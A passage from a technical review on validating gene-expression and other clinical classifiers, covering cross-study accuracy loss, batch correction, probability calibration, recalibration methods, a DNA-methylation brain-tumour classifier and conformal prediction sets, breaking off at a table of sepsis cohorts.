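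Specificity has a similar problem. Infection, inflammation and many drugs change gene expression in the blood, so a classifier trained with healthy volunteers as controls may detect illness in general. It would then give false positives in patients with other illnesses, and testing more healthy volunteers would not reveal this. The platelet study compared cancer patients, some already in treatment, with women who reported having no disease. Its AUROC of 0.85 therefore does not measure how well the test would distinguish breast cancer from other causes of an abnormal scan.

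Accuracy also depends on the share of people who have the disease. In one of the MAQC-II neuroblastoma problems, positive cases made up 9% of the training set and 22% of the validation set. A classifier with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95% would be 92% accurate in the training set and 87% accurate in the validation set. Accuracy falls even though sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which is another reason to report the two separately.

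### Outcomes that change their meaning

Two hospitals may define the same diagnostic label differently. Pathologists may draw the line between tumour grades differently, and the MAQC Consortium points out that the methods for assigning disease status change over time. If the classifier was trained on one definition and the new hospital uses another, some answers that are correct under the first definition will count as errors.

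Survival labels are especially prone to differ in meaning between hospitals because they can depend on how long doctors followed each patient. In *Associations of Normalization and Regularization with Machine Learning Overfitting in Cross-dataset Classification*, Deng and Zhang classified cancer patients as living or dead at the end of follow-up. A patient followed for six months is much more likely to count as living than one followed for ten years, even if their tumours are identical. Using a fixed period, such as survival at three years, removes this difference.

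Clerical errors also limit measured accuracy. As a control, the MAQC-II project asked teams to predict patients' sex, which is easy to determine from gene expression. Almost all the classifiers got the same eight neuroblastoma patients wrong. The researchers checked the records and found that three of the eight had the wrong sex written down.

### How far does accuracy fall?

The size of the fall varies a great deal between studies, and not all of it comes from the change of hospital. Korkmaz (2026), in *bioLeak*, separates some of the causes in ovarian cancer. The data cover 2,015 samples from 14 studies, each measured on 2,000 genes, and the task was to predict three-year survival. Korkmaz ran four versions of the analysis with the same type of penalised classifier:

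| Test design | Gene filter | Leaked features | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole studies held out | 100 genes | No | 0.610 |
| Whole studies held out | None | No | 0.682 |
| Ordinary five-fold | None | No | 0.717 |
| Ordinary five-fold | None | Yes | 0.810 |

The AUROC fell from 0.717 in ordinary five-fold cross-validation to 0.682 when Korkmaz held out one whole study at a time. The drop shows the effect of changing hospitals. In ordinary cross-validation, patients from the same study are in both the training and test sets, so the classifier can use patterns peculiar to each study, which is not possible when the whole study is held out.

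The 0.810 result came from features that Korkmaz added to demonstrate leakage, including a noisy copy of the outcome. The 0.610 result came from a version that kept only the 100 genes with the largest t-statistics in each training set, which discarded useful information that the penalised classifier could have drawn from all 2,000 genes. Because this filter also contributes to the gap between the two results, attributing the whole gap to leakage exaggerates its effect.

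A drop of 0.035 is small, but this was a favourable test. Each classifier trained on 13 studies, so patterns peculiar to one laboratory were unlikely to dominate, and every study included both survivors and non-survivors. Results also varied between the held-out studies (standard deviation 0.079). Holding out whole studies does not guarantee that training and test data are independent, because the same patient's tumour may appear in two public datasets. Korkmaz found 21,435 pairs of very similar samples divided between training and test studies. Many are probably distinct tumours that resemble each other, since the count depends heavily on the similarity threshold, but some may be duplicates.

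Deng and Zhang found much larger drops when they trained on one dataset and tested on another. When they trained on gene expression data from a set of 167 lung cancer patients in Singapore, their best classifier had an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out patients from the same dataset. The best AUROC on American patients was 0.599. When they trained on the American data instead, the best AUROCs were 0.925 on held-out American patients and 0.687 on the Singapore patients.

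Much of that fall probably comes from the small test set and the selection of the best result, rather than from geography. The 1.000 was measured on at most about 33 held-out Singapore patients, roughly eight of whom had died, and was the best result from many combinations of classifier, normalisation and gene filter. The figures for the other country are also the best of many, so even 0.599 may be too high.

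The same study shows that gains from preprocessing may not carry over to another dataset. In glioblastoma, a brain cancer, filtering the genes raised the AUROC by a median of 0.279 within the dataset but by only 0.001 in the other dataset. In lung cancer, the gains were 0.169 and 0.057. Deng and Zhang describe these as effects of normalisation, although the step mainly selects genes. They recommend the lasso, which had the highest or second-highest AUROC across datasets for all three cancers after this filtering. However, its scores were modest, at 0.66 to 0.79.

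The MAQC-II project gives the best evidence that careful internal estimates are useful. Thirty-six teams received the same six datasets, three from rodents and three from cancer patients, and built more than 30,000 classifiers for 13 prediction problems. They had to submit their final classifiers before the organisers tested them on samples the teams had not seen. The project measured performance by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for guessing. Across 18,060 classifiers, the correlation between internal and external performance was 0.84. For 13 classifiers that experts had picked in advance, one per problem, it was 0.95. The companion paper *Selecting a single model or combining multiple models for microarray-based classifier development?* reports a correlation of 0.93 for 8,320 classifiers from one team.

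These high correlations between internal and external performance show mainly that cross-validation separates easy problems from hard ones. The 13 problems included predicting sex, which is very easy, and predicting random labels, which is impossible. The choice of problem explained more than 65% of the variation in external performance. The correlations would be just as high if every internal estimate were too high by the same amount. Even for the 13 chosen classifiers, internal performance was higher than external performance on most problems. For some teams, the internal estimates were drastically too high, partly because of errors in gene selection and cross-validation.

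The teams also swapped the training and validation sets and repeated the whole process. Most got similar results, which suggests that their success did not depend on a lucky division of the patients.

### Designs that test for the fall

*Ten quick tips for ensuring machine learning model validity* recommends testing a classifier on new batches instead of merging all the batches and splitting the merged data at random. These tests vary in how much the new batches differ from the training data.

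Researchers with data from several studies can hold out each study in turn for testing, as Korkmaz did. This needs no additional data and shows how much performance varies from place to place, which a single average would hide. Researchers must select genes, tune the model and normalise the data without using the held-out study. The design tests the procedure for building a classifier rather than one finished classifier, and it works badly if some studies contain only patients or only controls. The studies in a public archive may also share a weakness, such as a lack of patients with diseases similar to the one being classified.

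A second option is to build the classifier on a hospital's earlier patients and test it on later ones. This tests the final classifier itself and can show whether changes in reagents, staff and recruitment over time reduce its accuracy. Both the MAQC-II project and the platelet study used a version of this method. Good results are only weak evidence that a classifier will work at other hospitals, because the hospital and its methods stay largely the same, but poor results are informative. The platelet classifiers, for example, failed on later patients from the same group of hospitals that had supplied their training data.

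The most demanding validation design uses patients from a different institution. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a reporting guideline, describes the ideal as a test of the final model on completely independent data, preferably from different investigators working under conditions set in advance. In this design, the laboratory, the patients and the doctors who assign the diagnoses all change at once, much as they do when a hospital adopts a diagnostic test. This makes the reasons for a failure hard to separate.

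Even an external cohort can be too easy a test. If it, too, compares obvious cases with healthy volunteers, a classifier that only detects illness in general will score well. A single cohort also represents only one other hospital, and if it is small, the confidence interval around the measured accuracy will be wide. The MAQC Consortium warns that researchers can use a cohort as a test only once, because a cohort that has guided changes to the classifier no longer gives an independent measure of its accuracy.

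### What batch correction can repair

ComBat, a widely used correction method, estimates how much each batch shifts and stretches the readings of each gene, then reverses these effects. Because a small batch gives poor estimates for any single gene, ComBat also uses information from the other genes. The correction works well when each batch contains a similar mix of diagnoses. Soneson and colleagues found that it improved classification when batch and diagnosis were only slightly associated.

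Batch correction can't separate the effect of the disease from that of the laboratory when all the patients are in one batch and all the controls are in another. Suppose a gene reads 3 units higher in the patients. The disease, the laboratory or both may have caused the difference. Removing it would also remove any real signal, while leaving it in the data would keep any batch effect.

With partial overlap, correction is possible but makes estimates much less precise. In the table of 45 and 5, the only trustworthy comparisons are between patients and healthy people in the same batch, and each batch has just five people from one of the two groups. As a result, the 100 people estimate a gene's difference between the groups only about as precisely as 36 people would in a balanced design.

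Batch correction can also make the test misleading. Analysts often give the correction program each person's diagnosis so that it does not remove the disease signal, and they usually correct the whole dataset before cross-validation. The test patients' diagnoses then influence the corrected data. In the simulations without real signal, Soneson and colleagues found that ComBat, a batch-correction program, did not remove the bias in cross-validation when batch and diagnosis overlapped.

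A hospital that adopts a classifier needs a group of samples, preferably with a known mix of diagnoses, to estimate a correction for its own laboratory. A single new patient doesn't provide one. The correction may also fail to carry over to new patients. One of the two platelet classifiers was trained with an adjustment for hospital, but its AUROC in the later patients was still only 0.55. Adjusting the measurements also can't make up for patients who were missing from the training data, or for a diagnosis that means something different in the new hospital.

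## Can the classifier's stated confidence be trusted?

Many classifiers return a probability along with the diagnosis, such as a 95% chance of AML. Doctors need this probability because the right action often depends on it. At 55%, a doctor would order more tests before choosing a chemotherapy regimen, and at 99% she might start treatment the same day, but the label is AML in both cases. The sensible cut-off differs between decisions. Surgeons who apply the 10% cut-off for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, could not rely on a label based on a 50% cut-off.

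A classifier's score between 0 and 1 can be used as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches the observed frequencies. The prediction strength that Golub and colleagues computed for each leukaemia sample runs from 0 to 1, but a value of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of such samples have the predicted type. Likewise, when 80% of the trees in a random forest vote for a diagnosis, the diagnosis does not necessarily have an 80% chance of being correct.

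### Good ranking with wrong risks

The AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so it does not detect wrong probabilities. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that were tested on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. QRISK2-2011 had an AUROC of 0.771 and NICE Framingham had one of 0.776, so they ranked patients about equally well. However, QRISK2 was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the customary cut-off of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206, almost twice as many.

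### Measures of calibration

Let p be the probability a classifier gives a patient, and let y be 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. The simplest check, overall calibration, compares two averages:

average of p − average of y

A classifier overestimates risk overall if its average predicted risk is higher than the share of patients who are ill. In a small test set, that share is an imprecise estimate of the true one. If 30 of 60 patients are ill, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 37% to 63%, so a classifier whose average prediction is ten percentage points too high could easily pass this check. Overall calibration can also be perfect when the individual risks are wrong, as long as the errors cancel out.

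The calibration slope shows whether the probabilities are too extreme. It uses log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which are zero at 50% and grow without limit as p approaches 100%. The analyst fits a logistic regression to the test patients:

actual log odds = a + b × stated log odds

The slope, b, should be 1. A slope below 1 means the high predicted risks are too high and the low ones too low, which is the usual result of overfitting. A slope above 1 means the predicted risks are not extreme enough. Analysts usually estimate the calibration intercept, a, separately with b fixed at 1. The intercept should be 0, and a negative value means the predicted risks are too high on average.

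Suppose a classifier gives a patient a 95% probability of disease, and its calibration equation has a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of zero. The stated odds are 95 to 5, or 19, and the log odds are 2.94. The slope of 0.5 halves this to 1.47, which corresponds to odds of 4.36 and a probability of 4.36/5.36, or about 81%. Nearly one in five of these patients would therefore not have the disease, rather than one in 20. By the same calculation, a stated 99% corresponds to about 91%.

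The calibration slope is also hard to estimate from few patients. If a perfectly calibrated classifier with an AUROC of about 0.87 is tested on 60 patients, half of them ill, the measured slope will typically fall between 0.5 and 1.5. If the classifier ranks every ill patient above every healthy one, the slope has no finite estimate.

A calibration curve plots the observed share of patients with the condition against the stated probability, and for a well-calibrated classifier it stays close to the diagonal. It can show errors that the intercept and slope don't, such as risks that are right at both ends and wrong in the middle. It also needs more data than they do. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the condition and 200 without it, and accept that small studies may have to report only the intercept and slope. They advise against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test,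 a common alternative that sorts patients into risk groups and returns a p-value. The test has little power to detect poor calibration, so a poorly calibrated classifier may pass it because the study has too few patients.

The Brier score is the average squared error of the probabilities:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of illness and the outcome, counted as 1 for ill patients and 0 for healthy ones. An ill patient given a 90% risk adds 0.01 to the sum before averaging, and an ill patient given 10% adds 0.81. A perfect score is zero, and giving everyone 50% scores 0.25. The score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell ill patients from healthy ones, so a low score doesn't establish that the probabilities are right. It also depends on how common the disease is. If 5% of patients are ill, giving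 everyone a 5% risk scores 0.0475, which is close to perfect even though the predictions don't separate ill patients from healthy ones. In a small test set, one confident mistake can dominate the result. A healthy patient given a 99% risk adds about 0.016 to the score of a 60-patient study, which may be more than the other 59 patients add together.

For the expected calibration error (ECE), the analyst sorts patients into groups by stated probability, often ten of them, and averages the gaps:

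ECE = sum over groups of (patients in group / all patients) × |average p in group − share ill in group|

Small groups make the expected calibration error (ECE) too high for a classifier that gives moderate probabilities. Among six patients who each have a true risk of 80%, the share who are ill will differ from 80% by 13 percentage points on average, so even perfect probabilities give an ECE of around 0.1. The ECE can be far too low for a classifier that gives only extreme probabilities. If it gives all 61 test patients a probability of 0% or 100% and is right every time, the ECE is zero, but by the rule of three its true error rate could still be about 5%.

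### How often do researchers check?

According to Van Calster and colleagues, several systematic reviews of clinical prediction models have found that researchers assess calibration far less often than discrimination, the ability to rank patients. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) describes a review of models for chronic kidney disease. That review found external checks of calibration for only eight models that predict who will develop the disease and five that predict its progression.

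These reviews mostly concern models built from ordinary clinical variables, so they don't give a rate for gene-expression classifiers. The problem could well be worse for those classifiers, because many studies of them report only accuracy or AUROC and have too few patients for a useful calibration curve.

### Why perfect separation produces certainty

Logistic regression, the standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, turns a weighted sum of gene readings into a probability:

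p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The program looks for the weights that make the training patients' actual diagnoses most probable. Suppose it finds weights that put every training patient on the correct side of zero, and one ill patient has a score of 1, which corresponds to a 73% probability of illness. Doubling all the weights raises that patient's score to 2 and the probability to 88%. Multiplying the original weights by ten raises the probability to 99.995%. Because every patient is on the correct side, scaling up the weights always makes every training diagnosis more probable, so no finite set of weights is best.

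In practice, training stops after a set number of steps or when the improvement becomes tiny, so the stopping rule determines whether a patient gets 99% or 99.9999%. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) point out in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that the result is nearly a step function, with outputs close to 0 or 1 for almost everyone. If such a classifier is right for 80% of new patients, it reports near certainty for almost all of them but misdiagnoses one in five.

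A full gene-expression table nearly always allows perfect separation, so unpenalised logistic regression on one will produce this near-certainty for any set of diagnoses.

A penalty on large weights keeps them finite, and Bai and colleagues note that it generally improves calibration. But the probabilities depend on the size of the penalty, which researchers usually choose for accuracy, and that size may not give the best calibration. Too strong a penalty pulls every score towards the average and makes the classifier underconfident, with a calibration slope above 1.

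### Overconfidence without separation

Logistic regression also overstates its confidence when the classes overlap too much for a perfect fit. In *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, Sur and Candès (2018) simulated 4,000 observations of 800 variables and generated the outcomes from a logistic model, so the method was exactly right for the data. Five observations per variable would be adequate by the standards of many textbooks, but the fitted weights were about 1.5 times too large. With ten per variable, they were still about 1.17 times too large. The bias was the same when the variables took only the values 0, 1 and 2, like counts of a genetic variant.

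The weights are too large because the fit uses chance patterns that make the two classes look further apart than they are. Each weight also has a random error, which spreads the scores out further without adding information. Bai and colleagues derive a formula that combines the two effects. If L is the stated log odds, then

actual probability = average over Z of 1 / (1 + e^(−(mL + sZ)))

Here Z is a standard normal variable, m is the number by which the stated log odds should be multiplied, and s measures how much the true log odds vary among patients who get the same stated probability. The values that Sur and Candès report for 800 variables give m = 0.48 and s = 1.2, so patients with a stated probability of 95% have an average true probability of about 75%. For 400 variables, m is 0.74 and s is 0.84, and the average true probability is about 87%.

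Bai and colleagues proved that, with enough patients per variable, the error is toward overconfidence at every stated probability above 50%. The error is roughly proportional to the number of variables divided by the number of patients, so doubling the patients about halves it. They found underconfidence only when they replaced the logistic curve with one designed to produce it, and only for stated probabilities between 50% and 51%.

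The theory assumes independent, normally distributed variables and no penalty, so it does not cover most gene-expression classifiers. It is more relevant when researchers take the common shortcut of cutting the list to 20 genes and fitting an ordinary logistic regression to 200 patients. They then have ten patients per variable, the same ratio as in the simulation with 400 variables. If they chose the 20 genes using the same patients, their probabilities are likely to be even more exaggerated than in that simulation.

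The variation that s describes limits how much any correction can help. In the simulation with 800 variables, about two thirds of the patients given a risk of 95% have true risks between 55% and 93%. Replacing 95% with 75% makes the figure right for the group as a whole but leaves it wrong for most patients. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (2022) reaches the same conclusion for unpenalised logistic regression, that calibration only partly corrects each patient's stated confidence.

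### When the disease is rarer than in the study

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated in its own study and still give the wrong probabilities in a clinic, because the chance that a patient has a disease depends partly on how common the disease is. Many gene-expression studies recruit about as many patients as controls, which is efficient for finding genes, but almost no clinic sees people with and without the disease in similar numbers.

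If the gene readings of ill people and of healthy people have the same distributions in both places, the correction is simple:

odds in clinic = stated odds × (odds of disease in clinic / odds of disease in study)

Suppose half the people in the study were ill, so the odds of disease were 1, and the classifier gives a patient a 95% probability of disease, or odds of 19. In a clinic where 5% of the people tested are ill, the odds of disease are 5 to 95, or 1/19. The patient's odds in that clinic are 19 × 1/19, or 1, which is a probability of 50%.

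| Share of people tested who are ill | What a stated 95% means |
|---|---|
| 50% (as in the study) | 95% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 1% | 16% |

The AUROC, sensitivity and specificity are the same in all four rows, so none of them would reveal the problem. Overfitting makes the problem worse. If the classifier also has a calibration slope of 0.5, a stated 95% probability of illness corresponds to an actual probability of 81% in the study and only about 19% in the clinic where 5% of patients are ill.

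A clinic that knows its own share of ill patients can make this correction without collecting gene data, by changing the classifier's intercept. But clinics usually differ from the training data in other ways too. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease developed on 5,677 patients, 31% of whom had the disease, and tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, 44% of whom had it. By the formula, the model should have underestimated risk in Innsbruck, but it overestimated risk, with a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63. Correcting for prevalence alone would have raised the probabilities and made the overestimation worse.

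### Methods of recalibration

Recalibration adds a step that converts the classifier's scores into better probabilities without changing the classifier. Researchers have to fit this step to patients whose data they did not use to train the classifier, because scores for the training patients are too extreme. They then need a third group of patients, or another layer of cross-validation, to test whether the recalibration worked.

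The smallest change is a new intercept, which moves all the log odds up or down by the same amount. Platt scaling also adjusts the slope:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b × score)))

Platt scaling estimates only two numbers, an intercept a and a slope b. If b is positive, the ranking of patients and the AUROC stay the same. But the method is itself a logistic regression, so if the scores perfectly separate the ill and healthy recalibration patients, the estimate of b grows without limit. Platt's original version prevents this by replacing the labels 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme values. With 30 ill and 30 healthy patients, the labels become about 0.97 and 0.03.

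Platt scaling has no fixed minimum number of patients, but the precision of the slope is a guide. For a classifier with an AUROC of about 0.87, the slope can be estimated to within about 0.5 either way with 60 patients and about 0.2 with 400. With 60, the correction could easily be larger than the error it is meant to fix.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. The program sorts patients by score and fits a staircase, merging neighbouring steps wherever the share of ill patients would otherwise fall as the score rises. The height of each step is the share of ill patients on it. Estimating a share near 80% to within ten percentage points takes about 60 patients, so a staircase with several intermediate steps needs several hundred. If the scores separate ill patients from the others perfectly, the staircase has only two steps, and recalibration changes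 every predicted probability to 0% or 100%, even if the original probabilities were moderate.

Eniolade shows that recalibration with few patients can improve one classifier and worsen another. The study used 24 ordinary clinical measurements, not gene expression, from 400 people in India, 62.5% of whom had chronic kidney disease. Five classifiers were trained on 279 people, and each had an AUROC of 1.00 on 61 others. Eniolade used the remaining 60 to fit the recalibration. Isotonic regression lowered the ECE of logistic regression from 0.345 to 0.022, while Platt scaling raised that of a support vector machine from 0.031 to 0.307. Eniolade suggests that the support vector machine's scores did not rise steadily with the true probability. That is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 1.00, and the small recalibration sample may be a better explanation.

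Eniolade then applied the best version of each classifier to 97 hospital patients in Boston, 24% of whom had the disease. The ECE rose to between 0.68 and 0.76. This was hardly better than a classifier that gave all 97 patients a risk of 100%, which would have had an ECE of 0.76. The change in prevalence caused only part of the rise. The Boston data also lacked seven of the 24 measurements, which Eniolade filled in with typical values from the Indian patients, and the AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.58. Eniolade calls this a stress test, not a proper external validation. Even so, the ECE near zero on 61 patients from the original source was no guide to calibration on the Boston patients.

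When there are many possible diagnoses, recalibration can itself overfit because it has many weights to estimate. Penalised recalibration adds a ridge penalty to keep those weights small. The number of patients it needs depends on the number of diagnoses, how well the scores separate them, and especially how many patients have the rarest one.

### A brain-tumour classifier with calibrated scores

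The best-known classifier to use penalised recalibration identifies brain and spinal cord tumours from DNA methylation, the pattern of chemical tags that cells attach to their DNA. This pattern partly reflects the type of cell a tumour grew from. In *DNA methylation-based classification of central nervous system tumours* (2018), Capper, Jones and colleagues assembled 2,801 reference samples from 91 classes, made up of 82 tumour types and nine types of non-tumour tissue. After filtering, each sample had readings at 428,799 DNA sites, about 150 times the number of samples. The smallest classes had only eight samples each.

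Capper and colleagues trained a random forest of 10,000 trees, each voting for one class. The vote shares were good at picking the right class, but they were not probabilities. Typical shares differed between classes, so the same share could be strong evidence for one tumour type and weak evidence for another. They therefore fitted a logistic regression that takes the vote shares for all 91 classes and returns 91 probabilities that add up to 1. This model has more than 8,000 weights, about three per sample, so it needed a penalty. *Sarcoma classification by DNA methylation profiling*, which uses the same method for another group of cancers, explains that the penalty also stabilises the estimates when classes separate perfectly.

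The vote shares for this step came from three-fold cross-validation, so no tree had trained on the sample it was voting on. The team tested the recalibrated probabilities with nested cross-validation. The error rate was 4.9% for the raw votes and 4.3% after recalibration. Most errors were mix-ups between closely related tumours that doctors would treat alike. When the team merged these tumours into families, the error rate fell to 1.1%.

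Capper and colleagues then set a cut-off below which the classifier reports no match. In cross-validation, the most probable class or family was correct for 2,769 samples and wrong for 32. A cut-off of 0.836 gave the highest Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), accepting 93.4% of the correct classifications and rejecting 93.8% of the wrong ones. A cut-off of 0.958 rejected all the wrong ones but accepted only 82.7% of the correct ones. Because routine samples tend to be of lower quality and get lower scores, they chose 0.9, about halfway between the two.

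The exact cut-off is somewhat arbitrary because it is based on only 32 wrong classifications. Two of the 32 scored above both 0.836 and 0.9, so raising the cut-off to 0.9 rejected some correct answers without catching any more errors. Even a cut-off that rejected all 32 could miss up to about 9% of such errors in future.

The evidence from later patients is much stronger. The team analysed 1,155 new tumours while pathologists, who did not know the methylation results, diagnosed them in the usual way. Of these, 51 samples were unsuitable, which left 1,104:

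| Result | Tumours |
|---|---|
| Score of at least 0.9, agreed with the pathologist | 838 |
| Score of at least 0.9, pathologist's diagnosis later revised to match | 129 |
| Score of at least 0.9, disagreement unresolved | 10 |
| No match | 127 |

The classifier was correct for 967 of the 977 tumours it matched, or 99%, if all the revised diagnoses are right, and for 86% if all the original diagnoses were right. The true figure is probably much closer to 99%, because the team re-examined the disputed tumours with further tests, including gene sequencing in some cases. But they re-examined only the disagreements, so any case where the classifier and the pathologist made the same mistake still counts as correct. The revisions mattered to patients, since 92 of the 129 revisions changed the tumour's grade.

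Five other centres used the classifier on 401 tumours. They matched 78% of the tumours to a class, compared with 88% in the original series, and revised the diagnosis in 12%, the same share as the original team. When two laboratories independently processed the same 53 samples, they never assigned a sample to different classes, though two samples scored just below 0.9 in one laboratory.

These results support trusting a score above 0.9, but they don't show whether a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of being correct. The scores also reflect the mix of tumours in the reference collection, where rare types are more common than in most hospitals. If a tumour type is ten times rarer, relative to the alternatives, in a hospital than in the collection, a score of 0.999 still means about 99%, but a score of 0.9 means only about 47%. This difference matters fairly little for the classifier because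 most tumours are easy to tell apart by methylation and get very high scores. It would matter more for a gene-expression classifier that addressed a harder question and gave most of its probabilities between 60% and 90%.

*Advancing CNS tumor diagnostics with expanded DNA methylation-based classification* (Sill, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2026) describes the current, larger version of the classifier, trained on 7,495 samples from 184 subclasses, and reports 95% accuracy in nested cross-validation. It also reports a Brier score of 0.028 and a calibration plot. The Brier score partly reflects the high accuracy, so the plot is more direct evidence that the probabilities are right. Both results come from cross-validation on the reference samples, not from new patients, and several of the researchers own shares in the company that sells the classifier.

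Sill and colleagues kept the cut-off at 0.9, partly because it is easy to explain to doctors. They also calculated the cut-off with the best Youden index for each subclass. The highest was 0.77, so 0.9 is cautious for most tumours. Some hospitals use 0.84 instead. In *DNA methylation profiling improves routine diagnosis of paediatric central nervous system tumours*, a study of 240 childhood tumours, researchers applied 0.84 to the original classifier and then to a newer version with 184 classes. They acknowledged that nobody had fully investigated the best cut-off for the newer version. Retraining a classifier can change what its scores mean, so a cut-off that worked for one version needs checking again for the next.

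## Can prediction sets or abstention supply the missing guarantee?

Conformal prediction replaces a classifier's predicted probability with a set of possible diagnoses, built to contain the true one for a chosen share of patients, such as 90%. It works with any classifier, even a badly overfitted one, and requires no assumption about how gene readings are distributed. The guarantee holds for any number of patients, which makes the method attractive for small genomic studies.

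### How split conformal prediction works

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. Suppose a classifier gives each leukaemia patient a probability of ALL and a probability of AML, and the researchers want 90% of the prediction sets to contain the correct diagnosis.

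1. They hold back some patients with known diagnoses, say 50, and train the classifier on the rest. The 50 are the calibration patients.
2. They run the classifier on the 50 and score each patient as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct diagnosis. A patient with ALL who was given an 80% probability of ALL scores 0.2, and one who was given 10% scores 0.9.
3. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position 0.9 × (50 + 1), rounded up, which is the 46th. Suppose it is 0.7.
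4. For a new patient, they list every diagnosis that would score 0.7 or less, meaning every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%. A patient with 85% for ALL and 15% for AML gets ALL alone. A patient with 60% and 40% gets both.

If the new patient comes from the same source as the 50, the score of their true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. The set contains the true diagnosis if that score is among the lowest 46, which has a probability of 46/51, or 90.2%. Tied scores can only raise this probability.

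The argument holds only if the new patient and the calibration patients are exchangeable. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, defines cases as exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same however they are reordered. In practice, this means the new patient could just as well have been one of the 50 calibration patients.

Prediction sets can reach their target coverage, the share of sets that contain the true label, even if the classifier has learned nothing. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are random noise, the sets are random selections of labels, just large enough to reach the target. Coverage is therefore not evidence that a classifier is useful.

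### Calibrating once on a few patients

The 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration groups the researchers might have drawn. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, object that this average describes a hospital that recalibrates with new patients before each round of predictions. A real hospital would calibrate once, or rarely, and its coverage would then depend on which patients it happened to use.

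With ten calibration patients, the position in step 3 is 9.9, which rounds up to 10, so the cut-off is the highest of the ten scores. Coverage falls below 85% if all ten patients happen to come from the 85% of patients with the lowest scores. The chance of that is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. For m calibration patients, a 90% target and continuous scores, coverage after one calibration follows a Beta distribution:

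coverage ~ Beta(m + 1 − l, l), where l is (m + 1)/10, rounded down

| Calibration patients | Distribution of coverage | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Beta(10, 1) | 20% |
| 50 | Beta(46, 5) | 11% |
| 200 | Beta(181, 20) | under 2% |

Kladny and colleagues checked this on microscope images of colon tissue. They trained a classifier to recognise nine tissue types from 10,000 images, then calibrated it many times on small groups of other images. With ten images per group, average coverage was above 90%, but 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%, almost exactly as the formula predicts. With 200 images per group, coverage never fell below 85%. The formula doesn't depend on the kind of data, so gene-expression classifiers should behave the same way.

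Kladny and colleagues conclude that guarantees for a single calibration set are useful only when the set is very large. That seems a little strong, since calibrating on 200 patients already makes a serious shortfall in coverage unlikely. But 200 patients is often the whole study, and any patient used for calibration can't be used for training. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest calibrating on about 1,000, which typically puts coverage between 88% and 92%.

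A stricter cut-off can compensate for a small calibration set. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) choose the cut-off so that coverage reaches a specified minimum with a specified confidence. With 100 calibration patients, for example, 95% confidence in at least 90% coverage requires the 96th lowest score instead of the 91st, which makes the prediction sets larger. With fewer than 29 calibration patients, even the highest score isn't strict enough, and the method can give this guarantee only by naming both diagnoses every time.

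### What 90% coverage permits

With two diagnoses, a prediction set can contain either one, both or, in some versions of the method, neither. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) describes two classifiers that both have 90% coverage. The first gives only the correct diagnosis for 80% of patients, both diagnoses for 10%, and only the wrong diagnosis for 10%. The second gives both diagnoses for 90% of patients and only the wrong one for the other 10%, so it is wrong whenever it gives a single diagnosis.

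If no sets are empty, then

error rate among single answers = (1 − coverage) / share of patients who get a single answer

At 90% coverage, a classifier that gives a single diagnosis to half of its patients gets 20% of those diagnoses wrong. A doctor could easily take 90% coverage to mean that a single diagnosis is right 90% of the time, which the method does not guarantee.

Coverage can also be very uneven between diagnoses. If 10% of the people tested are ill, giving everyone a prediction set containing only "healthy" achieves 90% coverage but misses every ill person. Mehrtens and colleagues found a milder imbalance in images of seven skin conditions. Overall coverage met the target, but it was too high for ordinary moles and too low for melanoma.

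Prediction sets can be more informative when there are more possible labels, though they may still not be. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (Hu, Tripodi and colleagues, 2026) classified breast and lung cancers from tissue images and gene expression. In all four tasks, average coverage reached 90%, and the sets contained 2.0 to 2.6 labels on average. The sets were largest for identifying the biopsy site in lung cancer, where only 1.4% had a single label.

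When the classifier's first choice was wrong, 73% to 87% of the prediction sets still contained the true label, which Hu and colleagues see as a safety net. These percentages follow from coverage and accuracy, so they add no new evidence. For the biopsy site, accuracy was 45.6% and coverage was 93.1%. If every set includes the first choice, the sets must contain the true label in 47.5 (93.1 − 45.6) of the 54.4 errors per 100 cases, or 87%.

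### Predicting sepsis deaths in unseen cohorts

Shukla, Tib and Garg (2026), in *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift*, tested conformal prediction on gene expression in blood. The task was to predict which patients would die of sepsis, a life-threatening failure of the organs brought on by the body's response to infection. They used 7,660 genes that four public datasets had in common:

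| Cohort | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| GAinS | 371 | 108 |
| GSE65682 | 479 | 114 |
| GSE95233 | 51 | 17 |
| GSE54514 | 35 | 9 |
| Total | 936 | 248 |

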